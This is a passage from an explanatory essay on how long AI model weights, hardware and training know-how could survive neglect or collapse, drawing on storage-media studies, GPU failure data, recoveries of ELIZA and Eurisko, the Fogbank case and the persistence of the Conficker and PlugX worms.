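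Together, the discs have lasted about 830 disc-years without a failure. If losses happen at a steady rate, that rate is probably below 0.4% a year, less than a tenth of what the previous section assumed. But all the discs came from one household and a handful of brands. The 60 GB model from earlier sections would also need 13 DVDs, and without extra redundancy, one bad disc would mean losing part of the file.

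Even an intact disc can't be read without a working drive. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *Non-current Portable Optical Media* (2019) lists the lack of working readers among the main hazards for old discs, and many new computers already come without an optical drive.

### Film, glass and DNA

The best-known attempt to store software for centuries is the Arctic Code Vault, in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, Norway. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, took a snapshot of every active public repository on 2 February 2020. It put the 21 TB on 186 reels of film, mostly as compressed QR codes, and stored them 250 metres deep in permafrost, according to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*. At that density, a 60 GB model would fill about half a reel.

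The film's stated lifetime varies fourfold between sources. Accelerated tests by the Norwegian research firm Norner gave 750 years at 21 °C and 50% humidity, according to ITPro's *Deep-freeze data that will last 1,000 years*, and colder storage should extend this. Freethink's *Inside the arctic vault protecting human culture from an apocalypse* gives up to 500 years, GitHub gives 1,000, and the vault's operator, in Arctic World Archive's *What “forever” really means in data storage*, gives over 2,000 under ideal conditions. The Norner figure is the most useful of the four because it is the only one that comes with its test conditions.

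Reading the film takes a camera, a light source and a computer. Freethink reports that each reel opens with instructions in five languages, and GitHub later added human-readable works on software and computers, which it describes in *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*. People without computers could therefore learn what the reels were for, but they would have to build a computer before they could use the code.

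The vault probably contains very few AI models. GitHub removed binary files (files that aren't plain text) larger than 100 KB, except in repositories that at least 250 users had starred. Weight files are binaries and are usually thousands of times larger than that limit. The leading programs for building and running neural networks in 2020 were in public GitHub repositories, so the vault preserves this replaceable software much better than it preserves the irreplaceable weights.

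Glass could last much longer. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to write data in hundreds of layers within a glass plate 2 mm thick. Its newest method works in borosilicate, a common glass used in oven doors. *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology*, from Microsoft Research, reports that accelerated tests suggest the data would last at least 10,000 years. Black (2026) reports in *Project Silica* that a borosilicate plate holds 2 TB, compared with 4.8 TB for the purer, more expensive glass the project used before. A borosilicate plate would hold about 33 copies of the 60 GB model.

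Data stored in Project Silica's glass plates would be hard to recover after a collapse. A microscope with a camera reads the plate, and a machine-learning model interprets the images because neighbouring marks in the glass interfere with each other. Recovering a neural network from the plate would therefore require another trained model. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* describes a simpler approach that puts QR patterns in glass. Microsoft ended Project Silica's research phase in 2025 without a commercial product, and Lauhoff expects no viable alternative to tape, hard disks and flash within ten years.

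DNA storage is at an earlier stage. In 2026 the Library of Congress prepared a vial of synthetic DNA for a time capsule that it intends to last 250 years, according to Artdaily's *Library to add cutting-edge molecular data storage device* (2026). The vial holds one gigabyte, so even a 15 GB compressed model would need 15 vials, plus a DNA sequencer to read them. Nobody has measured this vial's lifetime.

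No archive is publicly known to keep model weights on film or glass, and archivists haven't settled whether they should. An article in Inside Higher Ed leaves open whether preserving AI means keeping the models and their training data or only records of how AI systems made decisions. For now, any dormant copies are almost certainly on ordinary drives and tapes.

### How AI hardware fails

A stored model also needs a working machine to run on. The best records of hardware failures come from companies that train large models on thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and the GPUs' memory another 72, while power supplies caused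 only 3. At that rate, the GPU and memory interruptions in a year would equal about 9% of the number of GPUs. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so 9% likely overstates permanent failures.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from Meta for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Memory was the leading cause of interruptions, at 23%. Faulty GPU computation, previously the leading cause, had fallen to 7% after engineers fixed specific problems and isolated malfunctioning chips. Cooling caused only 2 of roughly 680 interruptions. This suggests that cooling systems are reliable when technicians are on hand, but it is little evidence of how long fans and pumps last without servicing.

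Some faults corrupt results without stopping the machine. Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 neighbouring weights in a 2-trillion-weight model had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers took between several hours and several days to trace such faults. An unattended system would have to find them itself or keep working with damaged weights.

Many other faults are easy to fix if somebody is there. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,168 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer over two and a half years. The most fragile component was a small control processor on the GPU. Over 99% of its errors left the GPU unusable until staff rebooted the whole machine, and one recovery took 23 hours. A memory error once persisted for 17 days because nobody had noticed that the GPU needed a reset. Without staff, faults like these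 would disable a GPU permanently unless software could do the rebooting.

Cui and colleagues also found GPU memory to be more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU's hardware, which seems to contradict Meta's experience. But Meta, unlike Cui and colleagues, counted whatever interrupted a training job, and most of Delta's GPUs were an older generation. Failure rates from one cluster may therefore poorly predict those in another.

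### An unattended cluster

Suppose 16,000 accelerators keep running with no repairs and 9% of the survivors fail each year. After about 81 years, 8 would be left, which is enough to run one large model. If the 9% is a continuous rate instead, this would take about 85 years.

Other published rates give very different results. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs from Titan, a supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years. About 22% of them suffered one of two major types of failure. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links both types to failing resistors on the circuit boards, which often forced the operators to replace the GPU. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported much higher hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters. The table applies each rate to every accelerator in the illustration.

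| Basis for the failure rate | Failures per year | Time until 8 of 16,000 remain |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | 3.5% | About 215 years |
| Llama 3 training | 9% | About 81 years |
| IBM, lower figure | 22% | About 31 years |
| IBM, upper figure | 46% | About 12 years |

All four results assume that the last eight chips can work together wherever they are. But the chips sit in servers, usually eight to a server, and large models rely on fast connections between them. If the network failed and nobody could move the chips, the model would need one server in which all eight chips still worked. If 9% of chips fail each year, the expected number of such servers falls from 2,000 to one in only about 10 years.

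Loss of power would stop the cluster far sooner. A data centre cut off from the grid typically runs on batteries for minutes and then on generators with a few days' fuel. Once that power ran out, the running copy of the model would be lost and only the files on the drives would remain. Working memory loses its contents within milliseconds to seconds unless the machine keeps refreshing it, as *Experimental Characterization, Optimization, and Recovery of Data Retention Errors* (2018) explains.

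A small remnant would be much easier to power. A modern server with eight accelerators draws roughly 10 kW, which a small hydroelectric plant could supply. With upkeep, the chips can last longer than their owners usually keep them. Analysts quoted in *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) say Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full utilisation. The main danger to an AI system in a data centre is therefore the loss of staff and electricity, which could stop it long before the chips wear out.

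Switching the machines off would prevent most of this wear, but they would still age. Capacitors can dry out and solder joints can crack in an unpowered server, and the start-up code on its circuit boards sits in flash memory that slowly loses charge. Nobody knows what share of today's accelerators would start after 50 years in a warehouse. The oldest are nowhere near that age, and the share can't be worked out from failure rates in working clusters.

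### Would a model survive a collapse?

MacAskill thinks weights and code would probably not survive a global collapse in usable form. Unpowered SSDs leak charge, old hard disks may need clean-room work before they spin, and data centres depend on air conditioning and fire suppression. If electricity grids were down for years, almost all unmaintained digital archives would eventually decay. Film and glass might last, but survivors might lack the equipment to read them.

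Compatibility is a second obstacle. Even with an intact file, survivors would need working chips, matching drivers (the programs that let an operating system control a device), compilers and much other software. Some high-end systems also won't run until they have contacted a licence server, which would no longer exist. MacAskill expects that by the time people could run a data centre again, the old machines wouldn't start. Any know-how that nobody wrote down would be missing too. MacAskill is mainly worried about losing safe AI systems and the research behind them, but the same decay would destroy dangerous ones.

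The measurements only partly support this. MacAskill's estimate that consumer SSDs may start to lose data after a few years fits a well-used drive better than a new one, and the discs and hard disks described above have mostly lasted for decades. But none of the field data cover even half of the century or more that MacAskill has in mind.

The compatibility argument is strongest for the largest models on their original machines. A compressed 15 GB model can run on an ordinary laptop, which a few solar panels can power. If none of the old machines work, the missing drivers no longer matter, because people who had built new computers could write new inference code for those, though they would still need a way to read the old drive.

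Readers who replied to MacAskill mostly accepted the physics and disagreed about what people would do. One was more optimistic about digital storage because data is so easy to copy. Any single device will fail, but people can keep copying the data to new ones, much as DNA outlasts the bodies that carry it. This reader thought a file would disappear only if society lost the ability to make drives and computers for long enough that every existing copy decayed, and accepted that a sufficiently bad collapse could cause this.

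Another reader expects survivors to try hard to save the most capable AI systems, and to succeed. For the first couple of decades, they could still run some of the old hardware and ask the AI for advice. They could move the weights from SSDs to hard disks and later to something more durable, while working out how to keep a few machines running with the least effort. This is physically plausible, since at first people would need to act only once every decade or so. But the scenario assumes that they have electricity to spare and consider the weights worth saving when many of them may be short of food. People might not make this effort for a model they knew to be dangerous, although it could survive unnoticed on a drive that somebody copied for other reasons.

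Matt Putz, a researcher who also replied, argues that a recovering civilisation would have strong economic reasons to study its predecessor, because scientists and investors could learn which technologies would work. He therefore expects it to invest heavily in recovering knowledge, including from old hard disks, especially once it was close to building advanced AI. By then its engineers would be far more capable than the first generation of survivors.

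Another reply disputes the physics, suggesting that civilisation would recover in less than a century and that hard disks would last that long. Iron Mountain's figures make that lifespan believable for some disks, but a century is about four times the age of the disks it examined, so the claim is untested.

How much data a skilled, well-funded team could recover also depends on the medium. A hard disk with a seized motor may still have an intact magnetic surface that a laboratory could read. Data is harder to recover from flash, although *Architectural Techniques for Improving NAND Flash Memory Reliability* (2018) describes methods that can correct errors even when there are too many for the drive's own error correction. These methods infer the original data from the remaining charge, so they fail once the differences in charge between cells have disappeared.

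## Case histories of lost programs and lost know-how

In December 2025, Al Kossow of the Computer History Museum recovered a 1973 version of the Unix operating system from a tape that had sat forgotten at the University of Utah for about half a century. *A tape I cannot read*, an essay on digital preservation, reports that only two blocks of data had read errors. The system now runs in an emulator. Kossow needed a working drive for that type of tape, software to interpret the raw magnetic signal and a good knowledge of 1970s tape formats. People have recovered other old programs after similar gaps, but what they had to find, rewrite or guess has varied widely.

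### ELIZA

The best-documented recovery is that of ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the early 1960s. ELIZA looks for keywords in what a person types and turns the sentence into a reply using rules from a separate file called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, makes it imitate a psychotherapist. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for studying how people and machines converse, not as a chatbot.

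Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA included the whole DOCTOR script but not the program's code. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the technology company BBN, read the paper and wrote a close imitation in Lisp, which was becoming the main language of AI research. BBN was the leading contractor for the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and Cosell's version spread between universities over that network. Weizenbaum's version ran on a computer that never joined it. In 1977 a magazine printed an imitation by Jeff Shrager in BASIC, the language of early home computers. It was a couple of pages long, so hobbyists could type it in, and it led to hundreds more imitations. The original became so obscure that for 50 years people assumed it had been written in Lisp.

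In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers and found a printout of the original ELIZA code. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team got it running. The program and its supporting code came to about 2,600 lines, mostly without comments, in two languages that hardly anyone now uses. Scanning software struggled with the faded type, so two members of the team typed in most of the code by hand. They then ran it through the original compiler on an emulated IBM 7094, the mainframe Weizenbaum had used. Another enthusiast, David Pitts, had already restored the machine's operating system on an emulator in the early 2000s, so the team didn't have to build one.

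Several functions were missing. The team replaced one with a standard library routine and rewrote another after finding its counterpart in a related set of programming tools. They found no description of a third, LETTER, but inferred from how the rest of the program used it that it sorted characters into 14 classes, and they wrote a new function to do the same. They then found that the part of the operating system that loaded programs was too limited for ELIZA. A larger version survived only as source code on old backup tapes, so the team compiled that too.

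ELIZA now started up, asked for the user's problem and crashed when it tried to reply. After a long search, the team found that one line of code had four zeros where it needed five. Once they corrected it, ELIZA held a conversation on 21 December 2024, for the first time in about 60 years. About 96% of the running code matches the printout exactly. This version is earlier than the one in the 1966 paper and doesn't support every kind of rule in the published script, but it reproduced the paper's famous sample conversation in all but two places.

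The imitations had already preserved Weizenbaum's basic method, the DOCTOR character and roughly what it was like to talk to ELIZA. Only the printout preserved a complete teaching mode. A user could type a plus sign to stop the conversation, then add or change rules and save the result. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the pupil in *Pygmalion*, because users could teach it, but the 1966 paper mentions this so briefly that imitators had almost nothing to copy. The printout also preserved a serious bug. If someone types a number, as in "you are 999 today", the program treats it as a memory address and crashes. Lane and colleagues left the bug in to keep the program authentic.

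ELIZA was hardly lost if the test is whether a successor does much the same things. Had it been dangerous, destroying every copy of the original after 1966 would have achieved very little, because ELIZA was simple enough for Cosell to recreate from the paper alone. Its simplicity also let the original code survive as a printout, whereas printing the 60 GB model from earlier sections would take 40 million pages, at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page.

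### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's programs were much harder to copy from a description. His program AM, written in the 1970s, started from basic set theory and rediscovered mathematical ideas such as prime numbers. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. The Eurisko entry on LessWrong, an online forum concerned with AI, calls it one of the first recursively self-improving systems. Eurisko became famous for designing the spaceship fleets that Lenat used to win a national tournament of the tabletop game Traveller in 1981 and 1982. The organisers then threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat came back.

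Lenat published papers about both programs but kept Eurisko's code private. Ritchie and Hanna complained in 1984 that even the thesis on AM was too vague for anyone to rebuild the program. Under one rule, for example, a certain kind of conjecture was interesting if it was "frequently used", with no threshold given. Lenat replied that the code behind such phrases was trivial, but conceded that it should have been available. When people asked in later decades, Lenat said he no longer had a copy of either program.

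Stanford had a copy the whole time, because in November 1972 its AI laboratory had begun running a backup program that saved nearly every file that lasted at least a day. Earnest's *Visible Legacies for Y3K* traces what became of the backups, which filled 2,984 tapes by 1990. Staff moved the data to 229 newer tapes, wrecking a tape drive, and then to hard disks in 1997 and 1998. Each move lost some files because the old tapes had deteriorated. Bruce Baumgart, one of the group, put the archive online in 2006, with the private files behind passwords.

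Lenat died in August 2023, and the password on his files was removed. That November, a Lisp programmer noticed a joke in Lenat's thesis that named the four files making up AM and advised anyone stealing it to take them all. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching for those file names and finding the archive, which also contained Eurisko.

Eurisko needed Interlisp, a programming environment that had been out of use for decades. By chance, a few of Interlisp's original developers had started to revive it in 2020. According to the Medley Interlisp Project's *2025 Medley Interlisp Annual Report*, they merged fragments of code that had last run about 20 years earlier on obsolete machines. A user, seveno4, then ran Eurisko in the revived system "with almost no changes", and the project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* lists it among the programs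 now working. The instructions in seveno4's *EURISKO* take only a few commands to follow.

Parts of the system are still missing or hard to use. When a Traveller player announced the recovery in the forum post *eurisko lives*, the people working on it had promised to release the files for the game but had not yet done so. The code is dense and often lacks comments, and White_Flame doubts that anyone will extend it without completely redesigning it.

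Eurisko's results also depended partly on Lenat, who used to leave the program running overnight, then delete its bad heuristics in the morning and add new ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and Eurisko 40%. Someone who runs the recovered code today doesn't have Lenat's judgement, which kept the program from getting stuck, so the old results may be difficult to repeat.

Eurisko is an example of incomplete deletion, although Lenat may never have tried to delete it. He said he had no copy, but an automatic backup had kept one for about 40 years. A company trying to delete a dangerous model would need to look for backups like this, including other people's. The Eurisko backup lasted only because people kept moving it to new equipment, and Earnest expects the archive to disappear after its current keepers die unless an institution takes it over.

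AI models today resemble Eurisko more than ELIZA in that nobody could recreate one from a paper alone. Cosell recreated ELIZA from its published description, but a published description of a current model leaves out its weights.

### Repairing a program without its source

Equation Editor, a small program for typing formulas in Microsoft Office, shows how people can repair software they cannot rebuild. The program did not change between November 2000 and November 2017, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Manually Patched Office Component*. Microsoft introduced a replacement in 2007 but kept including the old program so that people could edit existing equations, according to BornCity's *Has Microsoft lost access to parts of Office source code?* (2017).

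In 2017, researchers at the security firm Embedi found a dangerous flaw in Equation Editor. The program copied text into a fixed amount of memory without checking the length. If the text was too long, the excess spilled into neighbouring memory, which let an attacker run harmful code on the victim's computer.

Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, concluded that Microsoft had edited the program's machine code by hand rather than correcting the source code and recompiling it, as a software company normally would. The old and new files were nearly identical, whereas recompiling the program after 17 years would normally have rearranged much of it.

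Editing machine code is awkward because its instructions refer to one another by position. Inserting even a few bytes moves everything after them and breaks the references. Microsoft's engineer therefore had to make room within the existing code. 0patch, a service that repairs programs without their source code, found that the engineer had replaced a fast copying routine with a more compact one and used the freed space for a length check. If the text is too long, the program now copies only 32 bytes. Kolsek, who works on 0patch, found six other new checks and at first misjudged which of the seven blocked Embedi's attack, showing how easily even specialists can misread a program when they have only its machine code.

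Some people suspected that Microsoft had lost the source code for Equation Editor, but nobody outside the company has established this. Microsoft might have had the source but not the old tools needed to compile it. The 0patch post *Micropatching Brings the Abandoned Equation Editor Back to Life* (2018) concludes only that Microsoft could not use its standard process "for whatever reason".

0patch certainly never had the source code for Equation Editor, but it kept the program usable after Microsoft withdrew it. It did this with "micropatches", small pieces of code that its software adds to a running program in memory. Outsiders can therefore repair a program that its owner has abandoned.

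Neither the patch nor the withdrawal reached every copy. In August 2025, nearly eight years after the patch, *CVE-2017-11882 Will Never Die* (Mertens, 2025) described a malicious file that exploited the same flaw. Attackers presumably still use it because some people never updated their software. An AI developer that fixed a dangerous model would have the same trouble reaching copies outside its control.

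Engineers can fine-tune a neural network without its training materials, and they don't have to squeeze new instructions into old code. But while Microsoft's engineer could find exactly where the program failed to check a length and fix the flaw by adding a check, a dangerous tendency in a network usually has no single location. Fine-tuning might therefore suppress it in the cases that engineers test and leave it in others.

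### The Apollo 11 tapes

During the first Moon landing in 1969, a camera on the lunar module sent pictures in a format that ordinary television could not show. Ground stations in California and Australia converted the signal for live broadcast, which made the picture worse. They also recorded the original signal on reels of telemetry tape, which NASA later put into storage. Decades later, nobody could find the reels. *A tape I cannot read* says NASA most likely erased and reused them during a tape shortage.

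The converted broadcast survives, but the extra detail in the original recordings is almost certainly lost. Nobody can recreate those recordings the way Cosell recreated ELIZA, because they captured an event that will not happen again. A lost AI model falls between the two cases, because a new model might do the same things with different weights.

Even if the tapes had survived, they might have been unplayable. By the early 2000s only one suitable machine was left in the world, and NASA was planning to close the laboratory that housed it. NASA had a related problem with the pictures from its Viking missions to Mars in the 1970s. It had copied the data to CDs, but the viewing software dated from the missions and was no longer supported. Recovering 3,000 of the more than 56,000 images took two years. At that pace the whole collection would take about 37 years, although the work should speed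 up once people figure out the format.

NASA needed blank tape and reused the tapes that held the Apollo recordings, apparently without anyone deciding that the recordings should disappear. Some AI models may be lost in the same way, because storage costs money and companies therefore have a reason to overwrite old model files.

### Can people "uninvent" a technology?

People can lose the ability to make something even if the drawings and documents survive. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that this could happen to nuclear weapons, contrary to the usual view that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics is in textbooks. In the paper, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing one also takes judgement, which designers acquire by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions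 with real tests. Computer models of a nuclear explosion are approximate, so a designer has to know when to trust them. If design work stopped for a generation, nobody would be left to pass on this judgement, and a country that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent part of it.

They supported this with interviews with weapons designers and with the history of the bomb's spread. If all the knowledge had been on paper, later countries should have built a bomb much faster than the first. The Los Alamos laboratory in the United States opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of that bomb from spies but did not test its own until August 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

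These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Any country building its first nuclear weapon has to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years and enormous factories however good its designers are. A slow programme may therefore reflect a shortage of material more than a lack of skill.

An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s is harder to reconcile with the uninvention argument. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. They produced a credible design in about two and a half years. But they never had to build it, and whenever they proposed a test, the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. The experiment showed that outsiders could recreate the design on paper, but not how much skill they would have needed to build it.

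MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that nuclear weapons could be only partly uninvented. People would still know that a bomb was possible, which the first designers did not know, and a crude bomb would take less skill than a compact modern warhead. Relying on lost know-how is similarly risky in biology, where researchers have rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered from a company.

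The United States lost the know-how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank, which is part of the W76 warhead carried on American submarine missiles. Production ended in the 1980s, and the government needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the agency responsible for Fogbank had kept few records of the process and that almost all of the staff who understood it had left. The responsible agency spent $69 million solving the production problems, and the refurbishment fell about a year behind schedule.

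Los Alamos gave a fuller explanation in its 2009 account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. Engineers rebuilt the process from the old records, but the new material did not come out right. They eventually found that modern cleaning methods removed an impurity that had originally been present in one of the ingredients and was essential to the finished material. The original workers had not known the impurity was essential, so better records and interviews with every retired worker might still have missed it.

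Fogbank supports part of the uninvention argument, since the United States, a rich country with its own records, struggled to remake a material it had produced about 20 years earlier. But it did succeed, and fairly cheaply for a weapons programme. It also needed an unusually close match to the original material, because it no longer tests warheads by exploding them and has to rely on its earlier tests. Someone who only wanted a working bomb could have tried a different material.

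### Could people forget how to train AI?

Training a large model also takes know-how that practitioners don't write down. Published reports describe the design and the general method, but usually give much less detail about failed attempts, the choice of data or the early signs that a training run is going wrong. Tracing hardware faults that silently corrupt the weights, as Meta's engineers had to, also takes skill. A model could also depend on something like Fogbank's impurity. One of its abilities might come from an odd batch of documents or a bug in the data-filtering program, and a careful team repeating the work might remove the cause without realising that it mattered.

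If practitioners train no newcomers, such knowledge lasts at most one working lifetime. Suppose careers last 40 years and practitioners' ages are evenly spread. If recruitment stopped, half would have retired after 20 years and the last after 40. Fogbank had few makers, and nearly all of them were gone after about 20 years.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most clearly for models that already exist. A warhead ages, and making another takes a factory and skilled staff, whereas a finished model runs without the know-how needed to train it. Losing that know-how could therefore protect people from a dangerous model only if every copy of the model had also disappeared.

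AI know-how is also much more widespread than knowledge of nuclear weapon design, which governments keep secret and very few people have ever practised. Huge numbers of people have trained neural networks, and much of their code is public. A beginner with one graphics card can train a small model in hours, see what went wrong and try again, whereas a nuclear weapon designer has few chances to learn from tests. Practice on small models would restore only some of the lost skill, because the largest models have problems that do not show up in small ones. Rebuilding older models has also become much cheaper as hardware and methods have improved.

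A surviving model could help people relearn lost know-how. A language model trained on the research literature could suggest answers to questions that textbooks don't cover, such as why a particular training run was failing. Its advice would be limited to what it had learned from written sources and practice, so it might miss an equivalent of Fogbank's impurity. Still, people trying to relearn nuclear weapon design could not get this kind of help from a stored warhead.

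MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies better to the chips than to the software. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on machines that only a handful of companies can build, and small changes to the process can ruin the product. Intel long had a policy called "Copy Exactly!", which required new factories to duplicate even apparently trivial details of the old ones, because engineers could not be sure which details mattered. After a collapse, relearning how to make such chips would probably take much longer than relearning how to train a model.

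### The programs nobody found

These histories can show that recovery is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. ELIZA and Eurisko were famous, so people looked for them and publicised what they found. Suppose researchers once wrote 1,000 programs, 5% of them survive, and people announce every recovery but never notice a disappearance. The public would hear of 50 recoveries and no losses, even though 950 programs were gone.

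A few losses are documented. The Software Preservation Group's *Interlisp family* reports that Dan Murphy, who helped develop an ancestor of Interlisp, had a large archive of its old source code until a system administrator wiped the disks in 1987. Historians know about this only because Murphy was still there to tell them and they were already interested in the software.

The Stanford laboratory's files give a fairer comparison because they include obscure work as well as famous work. According to Earnest, all of the laboratory's digital records from the 1960s are gone, while most of those from the 1970s and 1980s survive. In the 1960s, users had to make their own backups, and the tapes didn't last. The laboratory also bought a $330,000 disk system in 1969 that began losing data if the room temperature changed by one degree Fahrenheit. The later records survived mainly because of an automatic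 backup program. If Lenat had written Eurisko at Stanford ten years earlier, it would probably have been lost too.

If a dangerous AI system were famous, historians, criminals and governments might all search for surviving copies, so it could be more likely to turn up than an ordinary program of the same age. But the authorities might also try to destroy it, which nobody did with ELIZA or Eurisko.

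Bias can also make losses seem more common than they are, because a program that people call lost may only be hard to find. Eurisko's code had been in the online archive since 2006, but for the next 17 years anyone listing lost programs would have included it.

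## Abandoned worms and released model weights

Famous lost programs are a biased sample, but a few abandoned computer worms have left a fairly complete record of how many copies survived. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, and some have kept running for years after their makers lost control of them or gave up on them.

The best-documented abandoned worm is Conficker, which appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, at first through a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. Infected machines checked a changing list of internet domains every day for instructions. From early 2009, a coalition of companies and researchers called the Conficker Working Group registered or blocked those domains, which cut most of the machines off from the worm's makers. The makers regained control of part of the network that spring and used it to sell fake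 antivirus software, but later abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the Working Group's records to measure how fast the remaining infections disappeared.

### Counting the infected machines

The records came from a sinkhole, a set of servers that logged the infected machines' daily requests without sending instructions back. They run from February 2009 to September 2014 and cover most infected machines in the world. They list internet addresses, and one machine can have many addresses over time. German internet providers typically gave customers a new address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep the same one for months. A weekly count of addresses would therefore have greatly overstated the number of infected machines in Germany.

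Counting addresses can enormously overstate the number of infected machines. The sinkhole logged 223 million addresses in 2009, but Senki's *Conficker Working Group* puts the number of infected systems that October at just over seven million. To reduce the overcounting, Asghari and colleagues counted the addresses that appeared in each hour, since a machine has little time to change address within an hour. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but this has little effect on the measured rate of decline if the missing share stays about the same.

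Infections grew quickly, levelled off, peaked in most countries around the end of 2010 and then shrank by a roughly constant percentage each week. In the median country the decline followed:

infections after t weeks = peak × exp(−0.009 × t)

Infections fell at a median rate of 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. The rate was about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. At the median rate, seven million infections would take about 34 years to fall to one.

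Later figures suggest that the decline slowed. Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* reports about as many detections in 2015 as in 2014, and more than 20,000 a month throughout 2016 and 2017. In PC Authority's *Forgotten Conficker worm resurfaces to infect systems with WannaCry*, Rodney Joffe, who led the Working Group, put infections at about 600,000 a year and said the figure had barely changed for at least five years. Ilta-Sanomat's *Kaaos iski yllättäen* cites a New York Times estimate of about 500,000 infections in 2019. If infections had kept falling by 37% a year from a million in late 2014, only about 100,000 would have been left by 2019.

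| When | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Over 7 million | Infected systems | Senki |
| Late 2011 | 1.7 million | Systems on which Microsoft detected the worm in three months | SecurityWeek |
| 2012 | 2.56 million | Trend Micro's detections in a year | Trend Micro |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Estimate from sinkhole records | Asghari and colleagues |
| 2015 | 298,000 | Trend Micro's detections in a year | Trend Micro |
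| 2017 | About 600,000 | Working Group's count for a year | PC Authority |
| 2019 | About 500,000 | Newspaper estimate | Ilta-Sanomat |

These numbers don't form a single series. Trend Micro sees only computers that run its products, so it probably misses many of the most neglected machines. Joffe's flat figure also conflicts with the steep decline in the sinkhole records up to 2014. Still, it would make sense for the decline to slow, because maintained machines drop out first, leaving a growing share that nobody will ever fix.

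### Why the infections lasted

Microsoft released a fix before Conficker appeared, but a third of machines still didn't have it in January 2009. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable the software. Asghari and colleagues found that infection peaks, per vulnerable user, were about 5.5 times as high in countries with a lot of unlicensed software as in countries with little. Peaks were also roughly twice as high in countries with low technological development. Together, the two factors explained 78% of the variation between countries. These are correlations between countries, so they can't show why any particular computer became infected.

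Updates alone would not have stopped Conficker, because it could also spread through flash drives and shared folders with weak passwords. Microsoft found that weak or stolen passwords accounted for 92% of infections, according to SecurityWeek. Some machines caught the worm again soon after a clean-up. According to Joffe, new infections were also replacing those lost when people retired their machines, much as someone keeping a file replaces lost copies.

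Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker infections fell no faster in countries with national clean-up centres than elsewhere. These centres, set up in several countries including Germany, Japan and Australia, worked with internet providers to warn the owners of infected computers and help them remove the worm. The providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some repeatedly ignored the messages.

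Replacing old computers probably did more, but even this worked slowly. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it could infect, so owners of infected machines seem to have been less likely than others to upgrade. Trend Micro found 41% of its 2017 detections of the most common variant in government, manufacturing and healthcare, where old systems are expensive to replace. Professionally run networks could do much better. Jisc (2014), which provides the network for British universities, stopped its own monitoring for Conficker because it received only a handful of alerts a day.

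Conficker's makers never came back, but the neglect that kept it alive also left infected machines open to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses recorded for GameoverZeus, a newer criminal network, also appeared in Conficker's records, or 6% when compared day by day. Joffe says that criminals behind WannaCry, a destructive 2017 worm, looked for machines with Conficker because the infection showed they were unprotected.

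### Two attempts at removal

PlugX is a family of spying software that Chinese state-linked hackers have used since 2008. In 2020 one group turned it into a worm by adding the ability to spread on flash drives, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. In 2023, researchers at the French security firm Sekoia found that nobody was using the internet address from which one version of the worm took its instructions, and they bought the address for $7.

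Aimé and Meslay (2024) expected to hear from a few thousand infected machines, but *Unplugging PlugX* reports requests from 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses a day, and from more than 2.5 million over six months. The daily figure is the better guide to the number of machines because, as TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* points out, a single device can look like several if its address changes.

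Sekoia could have sent a command that deleted the worm from every computer that made contact. But the command would not have cleaned the flash drives, which could infect the same computers again. The researchers also devised a method that cleaned drives, but only those plugged in at the time, and it involved changing people's files. Neither method could reach a computer that was offline.

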